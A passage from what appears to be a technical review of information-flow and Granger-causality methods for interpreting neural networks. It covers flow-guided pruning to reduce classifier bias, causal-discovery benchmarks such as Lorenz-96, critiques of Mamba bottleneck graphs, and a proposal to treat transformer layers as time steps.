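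$$F_M(V) = \max_{\mathcal{S}} \; I\big(M;\, X(V) \mid X(\mathcal{S})\big)$$

Here $X(V)$ is the activation of neuron $V$, and $\mathcal{S}$ ranges over all subsets of neurons in the same layer. The maximum gives a neuron credit for information that it provides only in combination with others. For an edge $E$ leaving that neuron, meaning a single connection with weight $w(E)$, the score is

$$F_M(E) = |w(E)| \, F_M(V)$$

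They call this weighting heuristic. Its rationale is that, for the same activation, a larger weight has more effect on the next neuron.

This score is not a Granger test, because it relates a neuron's activations across inputs to a label, rather than relating its activations over time to another neuron's future. The direction of flow comes from the known architecture. Pruning experiments with this score therefore address the broader question of whether a measure computed only from an undisturbed network can predict the effect of an intervention.

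In the feedback example, the measure gives the expected answer. After the first round, the sender's transmissions alone contain only noise, but combined with the receiver's estimate they determine $M$ exactly. The flow on the sender's transmissions starts close to the full uncertainty about $M$ and falls as the estimate improves, while the flow on the receiver's transmissions rises.

Taking the maximum also strangely assigns a flow of one bit to the connection that carries $K$ in the scrambling example, although $K$ is a coin flip by a node that never had access to $M$. The number of subsets is a more practical problem, as it was for Kořenek and colleagues' definition of a cause. A neuron has four subsets of other neurons to consider in a layer of three, but $2^{99}$ in a layer of 100.

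### Why pruning might not follow the flow

Pruning an edge means setting its weight to zero, which ablates one connection. Venkatesh and colleagues give two counterexamples to the idea that pruning must have the largest effect on the edges that carry the most information flow.

In the first example, a neuron's activation depends strongly on $M$, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its flow can be arbitrarily large, yet removing it does not change the network's output. The edge score handles this case because a zero weight gives a zero score, but it would fail if the zero weights came one layer later.

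In the second counterexample, one input gates another. Let $M$ be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let $W$ be independent of it, either 0 or −2 with equal probability. A neuron in the next layer adds the two and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When $W$ is 0 the output equals $M$, and when $W$ is −2 the output is always 0. The output therefore contains 0.31 bits about $M$. Removing $W$ makes the output always equal $M$, which raises this to 1 bit, although the flow of $M$ through $W$ is zero. Someone trying to suppress information about $M$ could not tell from the flow that removing $W$ would increase it.

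Venkatesh and colleagues therefore did not try to prove a guarantee. They measured how often the score works in practice.

### One hundred networks per dataset

They wanted to know how brain recordings could guide treatments that correct an unwanted bias in the reward circuit, and used biased classifiers as a stand-in. For each network they calculated one flow for the true label and another for a protected attribute, such as sex, that the classifier should not use. They measured bias by how accurately one can guess the protected attribute from the classifier's output, so 50 per cent means no bias when there are two equally common groups.

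The synthetic dataset had three input features. Two carried a signal about the label only when the protected attribute was 1, and the third was equally informative for everyone. The classifier had one hidden layer of three neurons. A second dataset came from the 1994 US census, with income above or below $50,000 as the label and sex as the protected attribute. Venkatesh and colleagues selected records so that two-thirds of the men had high incomes and two-thirds of the women had low ones. They trained a small network on three features and a larger one, with two hidden layers of three neurons, on five.

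The third dataset was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had five hidden layers of six neurons each and had to separate 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s. The protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. For each combination of dataset and network, the researchers trained 100 networks on the same half of the data, each from different random starting weights. They used the other half to measure flows and the effects of pruning.

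Estimating conditional information directly is difficult, so for the synthetic and census data they trained a separate classifier to guess the label or the attribute from the activations. If this classifier is right with probability $a$, and the two classes are equally common, the activations contain at least $1 - H_b(1-a)$ bits, where $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. An accuracy of 75 per cent implies at least 0.19 bits. They obtained conditional information by subtracting one such estimate from another and replaced negative results with zero. The flows are rough scores, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound and taking the largest of several noisy estimates tends to inflate the result.

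They then pruned each edge in turn, leaving the others intact, and recorded the change in the output's accuracy and bias. For each of these two measures, the table gives the correlation between an edge's flow and the drop when that edge was pruned. A positive number means that pruning edges with more flow tended to cause larger drops.

| Network | Edges leaving | Label flow and drop in accuracy | Attribute flow and drop in bias |
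|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Input features | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| | Hidden layer | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Census, small | Input features | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| | Hidden layer | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Census, larger | Input features | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| | Hidden layer 1 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | Hidden layer 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Digits | Hidden layer 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| | Hidden layer 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| | Hidden layer 3 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
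| | Hidden layer 4 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| | Hidden layer 5 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line fit explains. For the synthetic data, that share is 12 per cent for accuracy and 22 per cent for bias among edges leaving the inputs, and at most 4 per cent among edges leaving the hidden layer. The highest share in the table is 59 per cent.

In the digit networks, no fit explains as much as 4 per cent of the variance. Seven of the ten digit correlations are significant at the 5 per cent level, but one of them has the wrong sign, because in the last layer pruning edges with more attribute flow tended to reduce bias less. The significance tests also treat every edge as independent evidence, although many edges come from the same network, so they understate the uncertainty.

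Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the weak results in the final layers of the smaller networks to redundancy. Each of the two output neurons represents one answer to a yes-or-no question, so both carry the same information, and pruning one edge disturbs only one of them. For the digits, they suggest that no single edge matters much in a network of that size.

### Pruning several parts at once

To test whether the scores could guide a useful edit, they gradually reduced the weights of several edges or neurons together, choosing those with the highest ratio of attribute flow to label flow. For edges, they multiplied this ratio by the weight. On the synthetic data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2 points. When they reversed the ratio, accuracy held steady at first and then fell, while bias rose.

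On that dataset, the ranking partly reflected how the data had been constructed. The largest attribute flows came from the two features designed to be biased, and the largest label flows came from the unbiased one. It is reassuring that the measure identified these features, but someone could also have identified them by examining the features alone, without looking inside the network.

The census results followed the same general pattern, except that reversing the ratio raised bias only modestly. Pruning by flow also gave a useful trade-off for the digits, though it required more pruning, even though the effect of removing a single edge had shown almost no relationship with that edge's score. A ranking can be too noisy to predict the effect of removing one edge and still be useful for choosing a group, because errors partly average out and removing redundant edges together has an effect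 that removing only one does not.

The reversed ratio is a weak control because it selects the worst candidates. For the small census network, Venkatesh and colleagues also pruned the same number of neurons or edges at random. Random pruning did worse than pruning by the flow ranking and better than pruning by the reversed ranking. This is the most direct evidence that the flow ranking beats chance, but it comes from one small network design on one dataset.

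As with the Markov Brains, the evidence supports using the scores to choose where to intervene first, but not reading them as a causal diagram, because most of the variation in individual edges' effects is unrelated to their scores.

### How much of the score comes from the weights

An edge's score is the product of an information flow, estimated from recorded activations, and a factor read from the network's weights. For edges leaving the input features, the flow contributes very little. The input layer's activations are the data, which were the same for all 100 networks. Apart from randomness in the estimates, each feature therefore has the same flow in every network, and the scores of its edges differ only because their weights do.

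Most of the strong correlations in the table are in those rows. The exception is the first hidden layer of the larger census network, where activations do differ from network to network and the correlations are about 0.5. Even there, weights could explain much of the correlation. The controls did not include ranking edges by weight alone, which would have shown how much the recordings add and taken almost no extra work.

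Pruning whole neurons gives better evidence on this point, because the ratio used to rank them contains no weights. Pruning neurons by this ratio also beat pruning them at random in the small census network. In the census networks, pruning neurons gave a better trade-off than pruning edges, even when both removed the same number of connections. The recordings therefore seem to contain useful information, but that comparison cannot show that the edge score improves on the weights.

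Computing the flows also saved no work in these networks, because each has only 15 edges and pruning them one at a time takes only 15 evaluations. Training and analysing the 100 synthetic-data networks took 11 hours and 34 minutes on an eight-core computer. The same analyses of equally small networks on the census data took 1 hour and 25 minutes, mainly because simpler, linear classifiers could estimate the flows. Venkatesh and colleagues had brains in mind, where an intervention may be irreversible and it is impossible to try every one.

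A much faster estimate based on correlations took under two minutes and gave similar trade-offs on the census data, but it behaved erratically on the synthetic data. In the synthetic data, the two biased features have the same average for both values of the protected attribute. Only their spread changes with the attribute, and a linear measure cannot detect that.

### Other tests of information against ablation

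An earlier experiment helps explain why the digit networks gave such weak results. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) measured how much information each neuron's activation contained about the correct class. Because removing a single neuron often had a negligible effect, they set neurons to zero cumulatively, starting with either the least or the most informative. Their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons for digits and clothing images, and four larger ones for colour photographs.

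When all the neurons of a digit network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing random ones. Most of those neurons were in the first layer. They detected general features that individually carried little information about the class, but the second layer depended on them. Within a single layer, as expected, removing uninformative neurons generally did less harm than removing random ones, and removing informative neurons did more.

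This held for networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs, the most common design. With other activation functions, or with a standard technique called batch normalisation, the relationship was weak or unclear. When ranking units by flow, it is therefore safer to compare them within a layer before comparing them across layers. Venkatesh and colleagues took the ratio of two flows, which may cancel some of the difference between layers, but they did not test this.

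Amjad and colleagues also found direct signs of redundancy. In the fourth hidden layer of the photograph network, keeping 100 of the most informative neurons preserved full performance, yet they had to remove about 250 before the network lost its ability to classify. Removing any one of those neurons would barely change performance, however much information it carried.

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) trained 20 digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each and searched each layer for the group of neurons with the most synergy about the label. They reset the chosen neurons to their starting weights and retrained them with the rest frozen. Accuracy fell least when the chosen neurons were the synergistic groups, while choosing neurons for their individual information did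 about as well as choosing them at random.

That result need not contradict Amjad and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. Ablation tests whether a trained network relies on certain neurons, while retraining tests whether those neurons can relearn the task. A group of neurons could relearn it well even if the original network made little use of them. The result supports counting synergy, as the maximum in the flow definition does, but it is not a second test of whether flow predicts the effect of pruning.

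In the most direct extension, *Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making*, Mahon and Venkatesh apply the flow measure to recurrent networks, where signals can travel in loops as they do between the sender and receiver. But they say the field lacks a principled account of what information flows reveal about the effects of interventions.

Others have since built the idea into pruning methods. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) attaches an extra classifier to a trained network to estimate how much information about a bias remains available, and searches for a pruned version of the network that minimises this information. In *CutClean*, Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues (2026) place small classifiers at each block of a network to measure leakage of a private attribute, and increase the pruning to remove that leakage. They report that this greatly reduces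 private information while preserving accuracy on the intended task.

Both methods measure the information in order to reduce it during pruning. Their success shows that a network can often lose unwanted information and still perform its task, but a method that updates its measurements as it prunes can succeed even if the first ones poorly predicted which parts to remove. Testing those predictions would require scoring the parts once, in the intact network, and then pruning them in order of score without measuring again.

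## Benchmarks with a known causal graph, and sequence models trained to predict them

The flow scores were an attempt to describe the inside of a classifier. Researchers also train a network to forecast a set of time series, such as temperatures or gene activity, then inspect the trained network to learn which series influence which. This produces a graph of influence among the data series rather than among the network's own neurons, heads or layers. A forecaster could reveal that rainfall affects river levels without showing which of its neurons process the rainfall data.

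When the series are activation traces, the two graphs coincide because the data come from the network's own units. Researchers can apply methods designed for climate or genetics to these traces, and tests on simulated systems with a known graph give some idea of how well those methods would work.

### Finding links among many series

A fully conditional Granger test becomes impractical as the number of series grows. With $N$ series and $K$ lags, each equation has $NK$ coefficients, and ordinary regression has no unique solution once there are more coefficients than data points.

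A common remedy is the Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients that sets many of them to exactly zero. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, give the version for Granger causality as

$$\min_{A} \sum_t \Big\| x_t - \sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{(k)} x_{t-k} \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \big\| \big(A^{(1)}_{ij}, \dots, A^{(K)}_{ij}\big) \big\|$$

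Here $x_t$ contains the values of all the series at time $t$, and $A^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the weight of series $j$, $k$ steps back, in the prediction of series $i$. The first term is the prediction error. The second term groups the weights for all lags of series $j$ in the prediction of series $i$, so they tend to become zero together. If they are all zero, there is no link from $j$ to $i$.

With one lag, one source of variance 1 and the squared error averaged over time, the penalty moves the least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and a chance coefficient of 0.08 becomes 0.

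The Lasso assumes linear influence, stable statistics, no unrecorded common driver and few real links. It also handles redundant series badly. For the two exact copies worked by hand, every split of the weight between them incurs the same penalty, so the split is arbitrary. A nonzero coefficient also doesn't establish that a link is statistically significant. *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs* (2019) therefore uses the Lasso only to choose which other series to condition on, then runs a formal test of the link.

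PCMCI, a two-stage method from Runge, Nowack and colleagues' *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017), chooses what to condition on differently. The first stage starts with every lagged value of every series as a candidate parent, or direct cause, of Y. It discards candidates that have no association with Y, then those that lose their association once the test conditions on the strongest remaining candidate, then on the two strongest, and so on.

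In the common-driver circuit worked by hand, the driver's value $Z_{t-2}$ and $X_{t-1}$ both pass the first round, where their correlations with $Y_t$ are 0.89 and 0.80. The next round tests the correlation between $X_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ conditional on $Z_{t-2}$, the stronger of the two candidates. No correlation remains, so the test discards $X_{t-1}$.

The second stage retests every possible link, conditioning on the surviving parents of both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Conditioning on the effect's parents accounts for common drivers and indirect routes. Slowly drifting series can also look related by chance, so the test conditions on the cause's parents too. This leaves only the variation in the cause that its parents don't explain, which gives the test an accurate false-positive rate.

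Runge and colleagues tested this on the known influence of tropical Pacific temperatures on air temperatures in British Columbia, using 468 months of records. After they added seven artificial series that had no effect on British Columbia, full conditioning detected the link in 40 per cent of simulations, while PCMCI detected it in more than 80 per cent.

The proof that PCMCI finds the true graph given unlimited data assumes that every common driver is recorded, that the statistics are stable over time, and that no variable influences another within a single time step. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are statistically independent only when the graph implies it. The exclusive-or of two fair coin flips breaks this condition because the output is independent of each input alone. The first round of tests therefore discards both inputs, and the second stage tests each without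 the other and rejects it again.

Neural Granger causality drops the assumption of linearity. Tank and colleagues train a separate small network to predict each series from the past of all of them, and apply the Lasso penalty to the first layer's weights, grouped by input series. If all the weights from series $j$ are zero in the network that predicts series $i$, then $j$ cannot affect the prediction, so there is no link from $j$ to $i$. Nonzero weights don't guarantee a link, because their effects could cancel out in later layers. They rely on the penalty to make that unlikely. The method still assumes additive noise, statistics that don't change over time, and no hidden drivers.

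The methods' computational requirements grow differently. These figures assume five lags and, for neural Granger causality, ten hidden neurons per network. The larger size, 1,024, is the number of attention heads in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

| Method | What grows | Formula | 20 series | 1,024 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Coefficients | $N^2K$ | 2,000 | 5.2 million |
| PCMCI | Tests, at worst | $N^3K^2 + N^2K$ | 202,000 | 27 billion |
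| Neural Granger | First-layer weights | $10N^2K$ | 20,000 | 52 million |

PCMCI's worst case, which Runge and colleagues call "rather pathological", occurs when every series influences every other. This is more plausible in a transformer, because the residual stream lets almost any component affect later ones. PCMCI would be practical for transformers only if most of those possible influences were too weak to detect.

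### A ring of chaotic variables

Lorenz-96, a simplified model of climate dynamics, is a popular test for these methods because its equations specify the graph. Its variables form a ring, and each changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (x_{i+1} - x_{i-2})\,x_{i-1} - x_i + F$$

where $F$ is a constant that makes the system more chaotic as it increases. Each variable depends on itself and on three others: the next one round the ring and the previous two. With ten variables there are therefore 30 real links among 90 ordered pairs, and with 20 there are 60 among 380.

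The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 1,000 time points, Tank and colleagues' networks scored 0.99 at $F = 10$ and 0.92 at $F = 40$, where the system is more chaotic. A recurrent version scored 0.90 at $F = 10$ and 0.96 at $F = 40$.

AUROC does not depend on how rare real links are. Most links in the Markov Brains' motion-detection graphs are false, yet the graphs correspond to a respectable AUROC of about 0.82. In a ten-variable Lorenz-96 system, a third of the pairs are real links, so the same error rates would produce a graph with a much smaller share of false links.

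The known graph is also slightly idealised, because Tank and colleagues sample the system every 0.05 time units, and an influence can spread beyond the variables in the equation within that interval. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* lists sampling that skips steps among the known difficulties for Granger causality.

### Reading the graph from a trained forecaster

Tank and colleagues used separate networks because all the series share the hidden layers of a joint network, so its weights don't show which input affects which output. With many series, that means training many networks. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, argue that one joint network is enough. They agree that its weights are hard to interpret, but claim that a well-regularised network (one trained with restrictions that discourage overfitting)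 learns the Granger graph just by learning to predict.

The method extracts the graph by setting the past of one series to zero and measuring how much worse the trained network predicts each of the others. It repeats this comparison many times with random hidden neurons switched off, keeping the same neurons off with and without the masking. The score for a link is the share of repetitions in which masking raises the error.

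Their first experiments used three series of 1,000 time points each. When one series drove the other two, or two drove the third, the AUROC was 1.00 across three datasets. For a chain, it averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is consistent with two perfect graphs and a third scoring about 0.63. They also report success on a linear system with three lags, averaged over four runs, and on Lorenz-96 with 20 variables, averaged over two. The network did not need to be trained on masked inputs. The results are encouraging, but two runs of Lorenz-96 are too few to show how reliable the method is.

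Masking also differs from a Granger test, which fits a new model without the series. In the circuit with two exact copies, X and C, only X acts on Y. A network trained to keep its weights small would give each copy a weight of 0.25. Masking C then raises the error variance from 0.25 to 0.31, so C appears to influence Y. A model refitted without C would shift all the weight to X and lose no accuracy. Masking ablates the network's input, so it shows which inputs this particular forecaster uses. Randomly masking inputs during training should narrow the gap between the two methods, because the network then learns to predict without them.

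Others have used a gentler intervention on the input. *Transforming Causality* (2025) nudges each input of a trained transformer slightly up and down and records how the forecast changes. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, provide a theorem for this kind of sensitivity. They show that a link from X to Y at lag $\ell$ exists exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(Y_t \mid \text{past})}{\partial X_{t-\ell}}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

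This means a small change in that past value of X would alter the predicted distribution of Y. The theorem assumes faithfulness, a long enough window, no influence within a time step, and no hidden variable that creates false dependence.

In simulations, their transformers matched or beat established methods overall, with the clearest advantage on nonlinear systems and long lags. The simpler methods needed less data when the influences were linear. Hidden variables led the transformers to learn false links, while traditional methods that favour sparse graphs were less affected.

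The paper's title overstates the role of transformers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any model that fits the conditional distribution would work, so the theorem is about accurate prediction under strong assumptions. The transformer is a flexible way to achieve that accuracy.

### Mamba and its controls

The closest scrutiny of such claims began as an attempt to support one. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, trained Mamba, a sequence model that carries a running state forward from step to step, to predict the next values of several series. The model has a matrix $W_{in}$ that maps the series to an internal vector and a matrix $W_{out}$ that maps the vector back. Lade and colleagues multiplied the two and ignored everything in between:

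$$S = |W_{out} W_{in}|$$

They treated $S_{ij}$ as the strength of series $j$'s influence on series $i$. The graphs looked very accurate on simulated linear systems, but the claim failed when they ran a series of controls.

To test whether Mamba mattered, they compared it with four other designs of matched capacity, including a purely linear one, on six synthetic datasets with ten random starts each. The linear model did as well or better every time. Its AUROC was 0.99 on a linear system of ten series, compared with 0.93 for Mamba, and 0.94 on a chaotic system of three variables, compared with 0.52 for Mamba.

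In a linear model with nothing between the two matrices, the prediction is $W_{out}W_{in}x_{t-1}$, so $S$ contains the sizes of the coefficients of a one-lag regression. Lade and colleagues had therefore rediscovered linear Granger analysis. In Mamba, the product $W_{out}W_{in}$ leaves out the nonlinear calculation between the two matrices, so there is less reason to expect it to match the graph.

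In a comparison with the Lasso across 48 synthetic settings, the bottleneck (a model that passes the series through a small internal vector) recovered the graph better than the best tuned regression in six settings and predicted better in none. On simulated nonlinear processes with 20 series, the Lasso scored 0.98 and the bottleneck 0.73. The bottleneck's forecasts weren't excellent, which also undermines the idea that the graph is a by-product of excellent forecasting.

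On Lorenz-96 with ten variables and $F = 10$, PCMCI scored 0.986, pairwise Granger tests 0.979 and the Lasso 0.974. A bottleneck with several lags scored 0.916 and Mamba 0.722. Only PCMCI+, a variant that also looks for links within a time step, did worse, at 0.669. (Lade and colleagues list the system as having 90 edges, but that is the number of ordered pairs.)

A linear, pairwise test does surprisingly well on this nonlinear system, partly because of the form of the equation. When $F$ is positive, the variables have a positive average, so $x_{i+1}$ tends to push $x_i$ up and $x_{i-2}$ tends to push it down. A linear regression can detect such consistent effects. The variables also don't copy each other or settle into a shared cycle, two of the main causes of error in the crab circuit and the circuits worked by hand. Success on Lorenz-96 is therefore weak evidence that a method would work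 on a network with redundant units.

Lade and colleagues also checked whether their scores depended on what they counted as a real link. In one set of climate records, they initially counted links in both directions between El Niño temperatures and the Southern Oscillation Index. The two series are the same physical signal with opposite signs, so any method that detects strong correlation finds both links. Removing these links moved pairwise Granger from first place (0.819) to last (0.605). Near-copies of a signal in a residual stream could inflate a score in the same way.

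### When more data looks like better data

In early results, adding data from interventions that overrode one series at a time seemed to help the bottleneck much more than the Lasso, with $p < 10^{-5}$ in all 12 settings. But this also made the dataset larger, by ten stretches of data when there were ten series.

A third dataset, as large as the combined one but with no interventions, controlled for sample size, which accounted for about 60 per cent of the apparent advantage. Running more than the original 20 random starts per setting would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

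The bottleneck's advantage over the Lasso also depended on the type of intervention. Lade and colleagues first replaced each value of the chosen series with a new random number. When they instead held the series at a constant value, the standard kind of intervention in causal theory, the advantage was significant in only three of the 12 settings and averaged 0.002. When they added noise to the series without replacing it, the advantage was significant in six settings and averaged 0.008.

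Finally, the size-matched comparison with other methods showed that the benefit of random forcing was not specific to the neural network. Pairwise Granger tests gained 0.095 with 30 series, while the bottleneck gained at most 0.054.

Lade and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to robustness. While an experimenter is replacing a series with random numbers, its values no longer depend on its real causes, which corrupts any equation fitted to predict it. This lowered the Lasso's score by 0.19 with ten series. Random forcing may also help by adding variation to the source, whereas holding a series constant removes it. In the alternating circuit worked by hand, the connection became visible only when X was irregular.

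None of this is evidence against ablation or patching. Lade and colleagues tested only whether a predictor recovers a better graph when its training data include interventions. A researcher who knows which series the experimenter replaced, and when, can do more by excluding those stretches when fitting that series' own equation and comparing the other series with and without the intervention.

Their results also don't refute those of Wang and colleagues, who measured how forecasts respond to inputs instead of multiplying two weight matrices. The bottleneck's one success was on a mildly nonlinear system, where it beat the best regression by an average of 0.121, but only at a single combination of size and recording length. Neither paper rules out neural forecasters being useful where influences are nonlinear. A new method should still have to beat the Lasso and an ordinary Granger test on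 the same data.

### From the data's graph to the network's

Even a perfect graph of the data would leave the forecaster's internal organisation almost entirely undetermined. Suppose a linear bottleneck has two hidden units with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$. Replacing them with $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$, and adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate, changes neither the forecasts nor $S$, but each hidden unit now carries a different mixture of the inputs. The same is true of any invertible mixing of the hidden units, so $S$ cannot show what any one of them does.

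Wang and colleagues found a related problem with attention scores. In one-layer transformers, the scores gave a fairly accurate graph of the data, but in deeper ones they revealed little, because each layer mixes information from different positions before the next layer processes it. Interpreting a language model's attention scores as a diagram of influence raises the same problem.

Input sensitivities are better evidence, but only about how the network's forecast depends on its inputs. Changing an input and observing the forecast is an intervention on the network, so it shows directly whether the forecast depends on that input. The assumptions about hidden drivers and faithfulness are needed only to conclude that one series influences another in the world. To learn how units inside the network affect each other, a researcher has to change or record the units themselves.

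### Is next-token prediction a form of Granger inference?

In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai (2025) makes the broader claim that a language model's apparent reasoning "reduces to Granger causal inference". Bai starts from a general form of Granger's definition, in which a series causes a later event if removing the series' history from the available information changes the event's probability. Here the series is the prompt, the event is the next token, and the available information is the model's parameters, the prompt and the text generated so far. If the model's output depends on the prompt, removing the prompt changes the probabilities, so the prompt Granger-causes every token of the answer.

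This follows from the definition, but the condition cannot distinguish reasoning from copying, because a program that repeats its prompt word for word also satisfies it.

Satisfying Granger's definition is also different from carrying out Granger inference. The temperature of a room Granger-causes the switching of its heater, but the thermostat does not infer causes. Bai's argument shows that an observer could use the prompt to predict the answer, but not that the model compares predictions with and without a series, as a Granger test does.

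Bai's measure of the prompt's influence is more useful than the label. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the next token's probability with the prompt and its probability without it. If the prompt raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.8, the value is $\ln 80$, or about 4.4. Adding up these values over the tokens of an answer, then averaging over possible prompts and answers, gives a quantity closely related to transfer entropy. Strictly, the probability without the prompt should be an average over all the prompts that might have come before, which is harder to calculate than deleting the prompt and rerunning the model.

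Bai then concludes that a language model trained only on passively collected text cannot get beyond the lowest of Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, which is also where Bai places Granger causality. The levels, from lowest to highest, cover what goes with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. Data from the lowest level cannot answer questions from the higher ones without causal assumptions.

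Pearl's result limits what anyone can conclude from observational data alone, but text also contains the results of randomised trials, descriptions of mechanisms and its writers' causal assumptions. A model that runs code and reads the output also carries out its own interventions. Bai replies that models only imitate the causal language of human authors. That might be true, but calling next-token prediction Granger inference does not settle the question. The way to find out is to give a model unfamiliar systems and check its predictions about interventions on them.

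Even if Bai were right, the claim would be only about the model's input and output tokens, and we could not infer from it whether one attention head influences another.

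## A transformer with its layers treated as time steps

A Granger test between two attention heads needs a time axis. Depth is the obvious one to try, because a transformer computes its layers in order. Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, a page in an online guide to testing explanations of neural networks, proposes treating an early layer's activations as the past and a later layer's as the future. The guide reports no results, and nobody else appears to have published any, so for now we can judge the proposal only by working out what it would measure.

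### The proposal

The guide adapts Schreiber's transfer entropy. For a component X in one layer and a component Y in a later layer, it defines

$$T_{X \to Y} = I\big(Y; X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y) \setminus X\big)$$

where $I$ is conditional mutual information and $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$, the parents of Y, contains every component that could influence Y. The score is therefore the information that X gives about Y beyond what all of Y's other possible causes give.

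The oCSE procedure estimates this score for every pair of components. It uses stability selection, which means it repeats the estimates on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the edges that recur in more than a chosen fraction of them. The guide's example command uses 40 prompts and two tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". In subject-verb agreement (SVA), it has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

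Mechanistic Validity treats the resulting edges only as candidates and says to confirm the most promising ones by activation patching or a similar intervention. The results from the Markov Brains supported this use of Granger causality as a screening tool.

The guide also suggests comparing the whole graph with a circuit found by intervention, using the structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges that appear in one graph but not the other. This is a poor score when real links are rare. GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers. Suppose 100 of these pairs have real links. At the error rates from the motion-detection task, a test would miss 30 of them and report 602 false ones, for a distance of 632, while an empty graph would have a distance of only 100.

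Other pages describe the same script differently. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* writes $A_i^{\ell}$ for the activation of head $i$ in layer $\ell$, and says that head $i$ Granger-causes head $j$ if

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(A_j^{\ell+k} \mid A_j^{\ell+k-1}\big) > \mathrm{Var}\big(A_j^{\ell+k} \mid A_j^{\ell+k-1}, A_i^{\ell}\big)$$

This conditions only on the receiving head's own value one layer earlier, as does the formula in Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy*. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* multiplies the variance of the source by the squared gradient of the target with respect to the source. When gradients take too much compute, it uses the share of the target's variance that a regression on the source explains instead. These are different quantities, and they can give different results even on whether there is any influence.

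### Optimal causation entropy

Elsewhere, oCSE stands for optimal causation entropy, a method by Jie Sun, Dane Taylor and Erik Bollt. *CausationEntropy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) uses the abbreviation for its software implementation of that method. The guide may well have taken the name from Sun, Taylor and Bollt, since both methods rely on conditional mutual information. But the guide spells out the abbreviation in other ways, the procedures differ, and none of the four pages describing the script lists their work as a source.

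*Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* defines the causation entropy from X to Y, given a set of units K, as the information that X gives about Y's next value beyond what K's current values give. If K contains only Y, the causation entropy is transfer entropy with one step of history. The central theorem is that Y's direct causes are the smallest set of units that together give the most information about Y's next value.

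The algorithm finds that set in two stages. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the unit that gives the most new information, until no remaining unit gives any. It then tests each unit in the set conditional on the others and removes any that add no information. Because real estimates are never exactly zero, Slote and colleagues' software compares each one with estimates from shuffled data, using 200 shuffles by default. The method does not include stability selection.

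This stepwise search conditions on a few chosen units, while the guide's formula conditions on every possible parent at once. The proof behind the search assumes that the same rule governs every step. Layers with different weights violate this assumption, but a researcher can avoid the problem by analysing each layer separately. The proof also assumes that each cause has a detectable effect whatever else the test conditions on. Duplicate heads would violate this second assumption, as the two copies did in the circuits worked by hand.

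### What the architecture settles in advance

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that one can treat a network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. In a transformer, each block receives input from shallower blocks at the same token position or earlier ones, as Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. On a fixed text, a head can therefore influence only heads in later layers, at its own position or later positions. Heads in the same layer cannot influence each other because they run in parallel.

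Within a forward pass, an attention head can influence only heads in later layers, which rules out 11,088 of the 20,592 ordered pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Economists use Granger tests partly to find out which way influence runs, but in a transformer the direction is already known. The open question is which of the 9,504 permitted paths the model uses on a given kind of text.

When the model generates its own text, influence can also travel through the tokens. The deep layers determine the next token, which then enters the first layer as input at the next position, so a head in layer 10 can influence a head in layer 2 one position later. Each token carries little information, at most 15.6 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

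Mozer and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the design, because shallow layers cannot use what deep layers have computed unless the model outputs it as text. If a model identifies "bank" as a riverbank only in its sixth layer, the first five layers at later positions cannot use that interpretation. Some newer designs send activations from deep layers back to shallow ones. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers several times, so its last layer can influence its first on the next pass. The usual order still holds if a researcher counts each pass as a new set of layers.

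### Two heads and four conditioning sets

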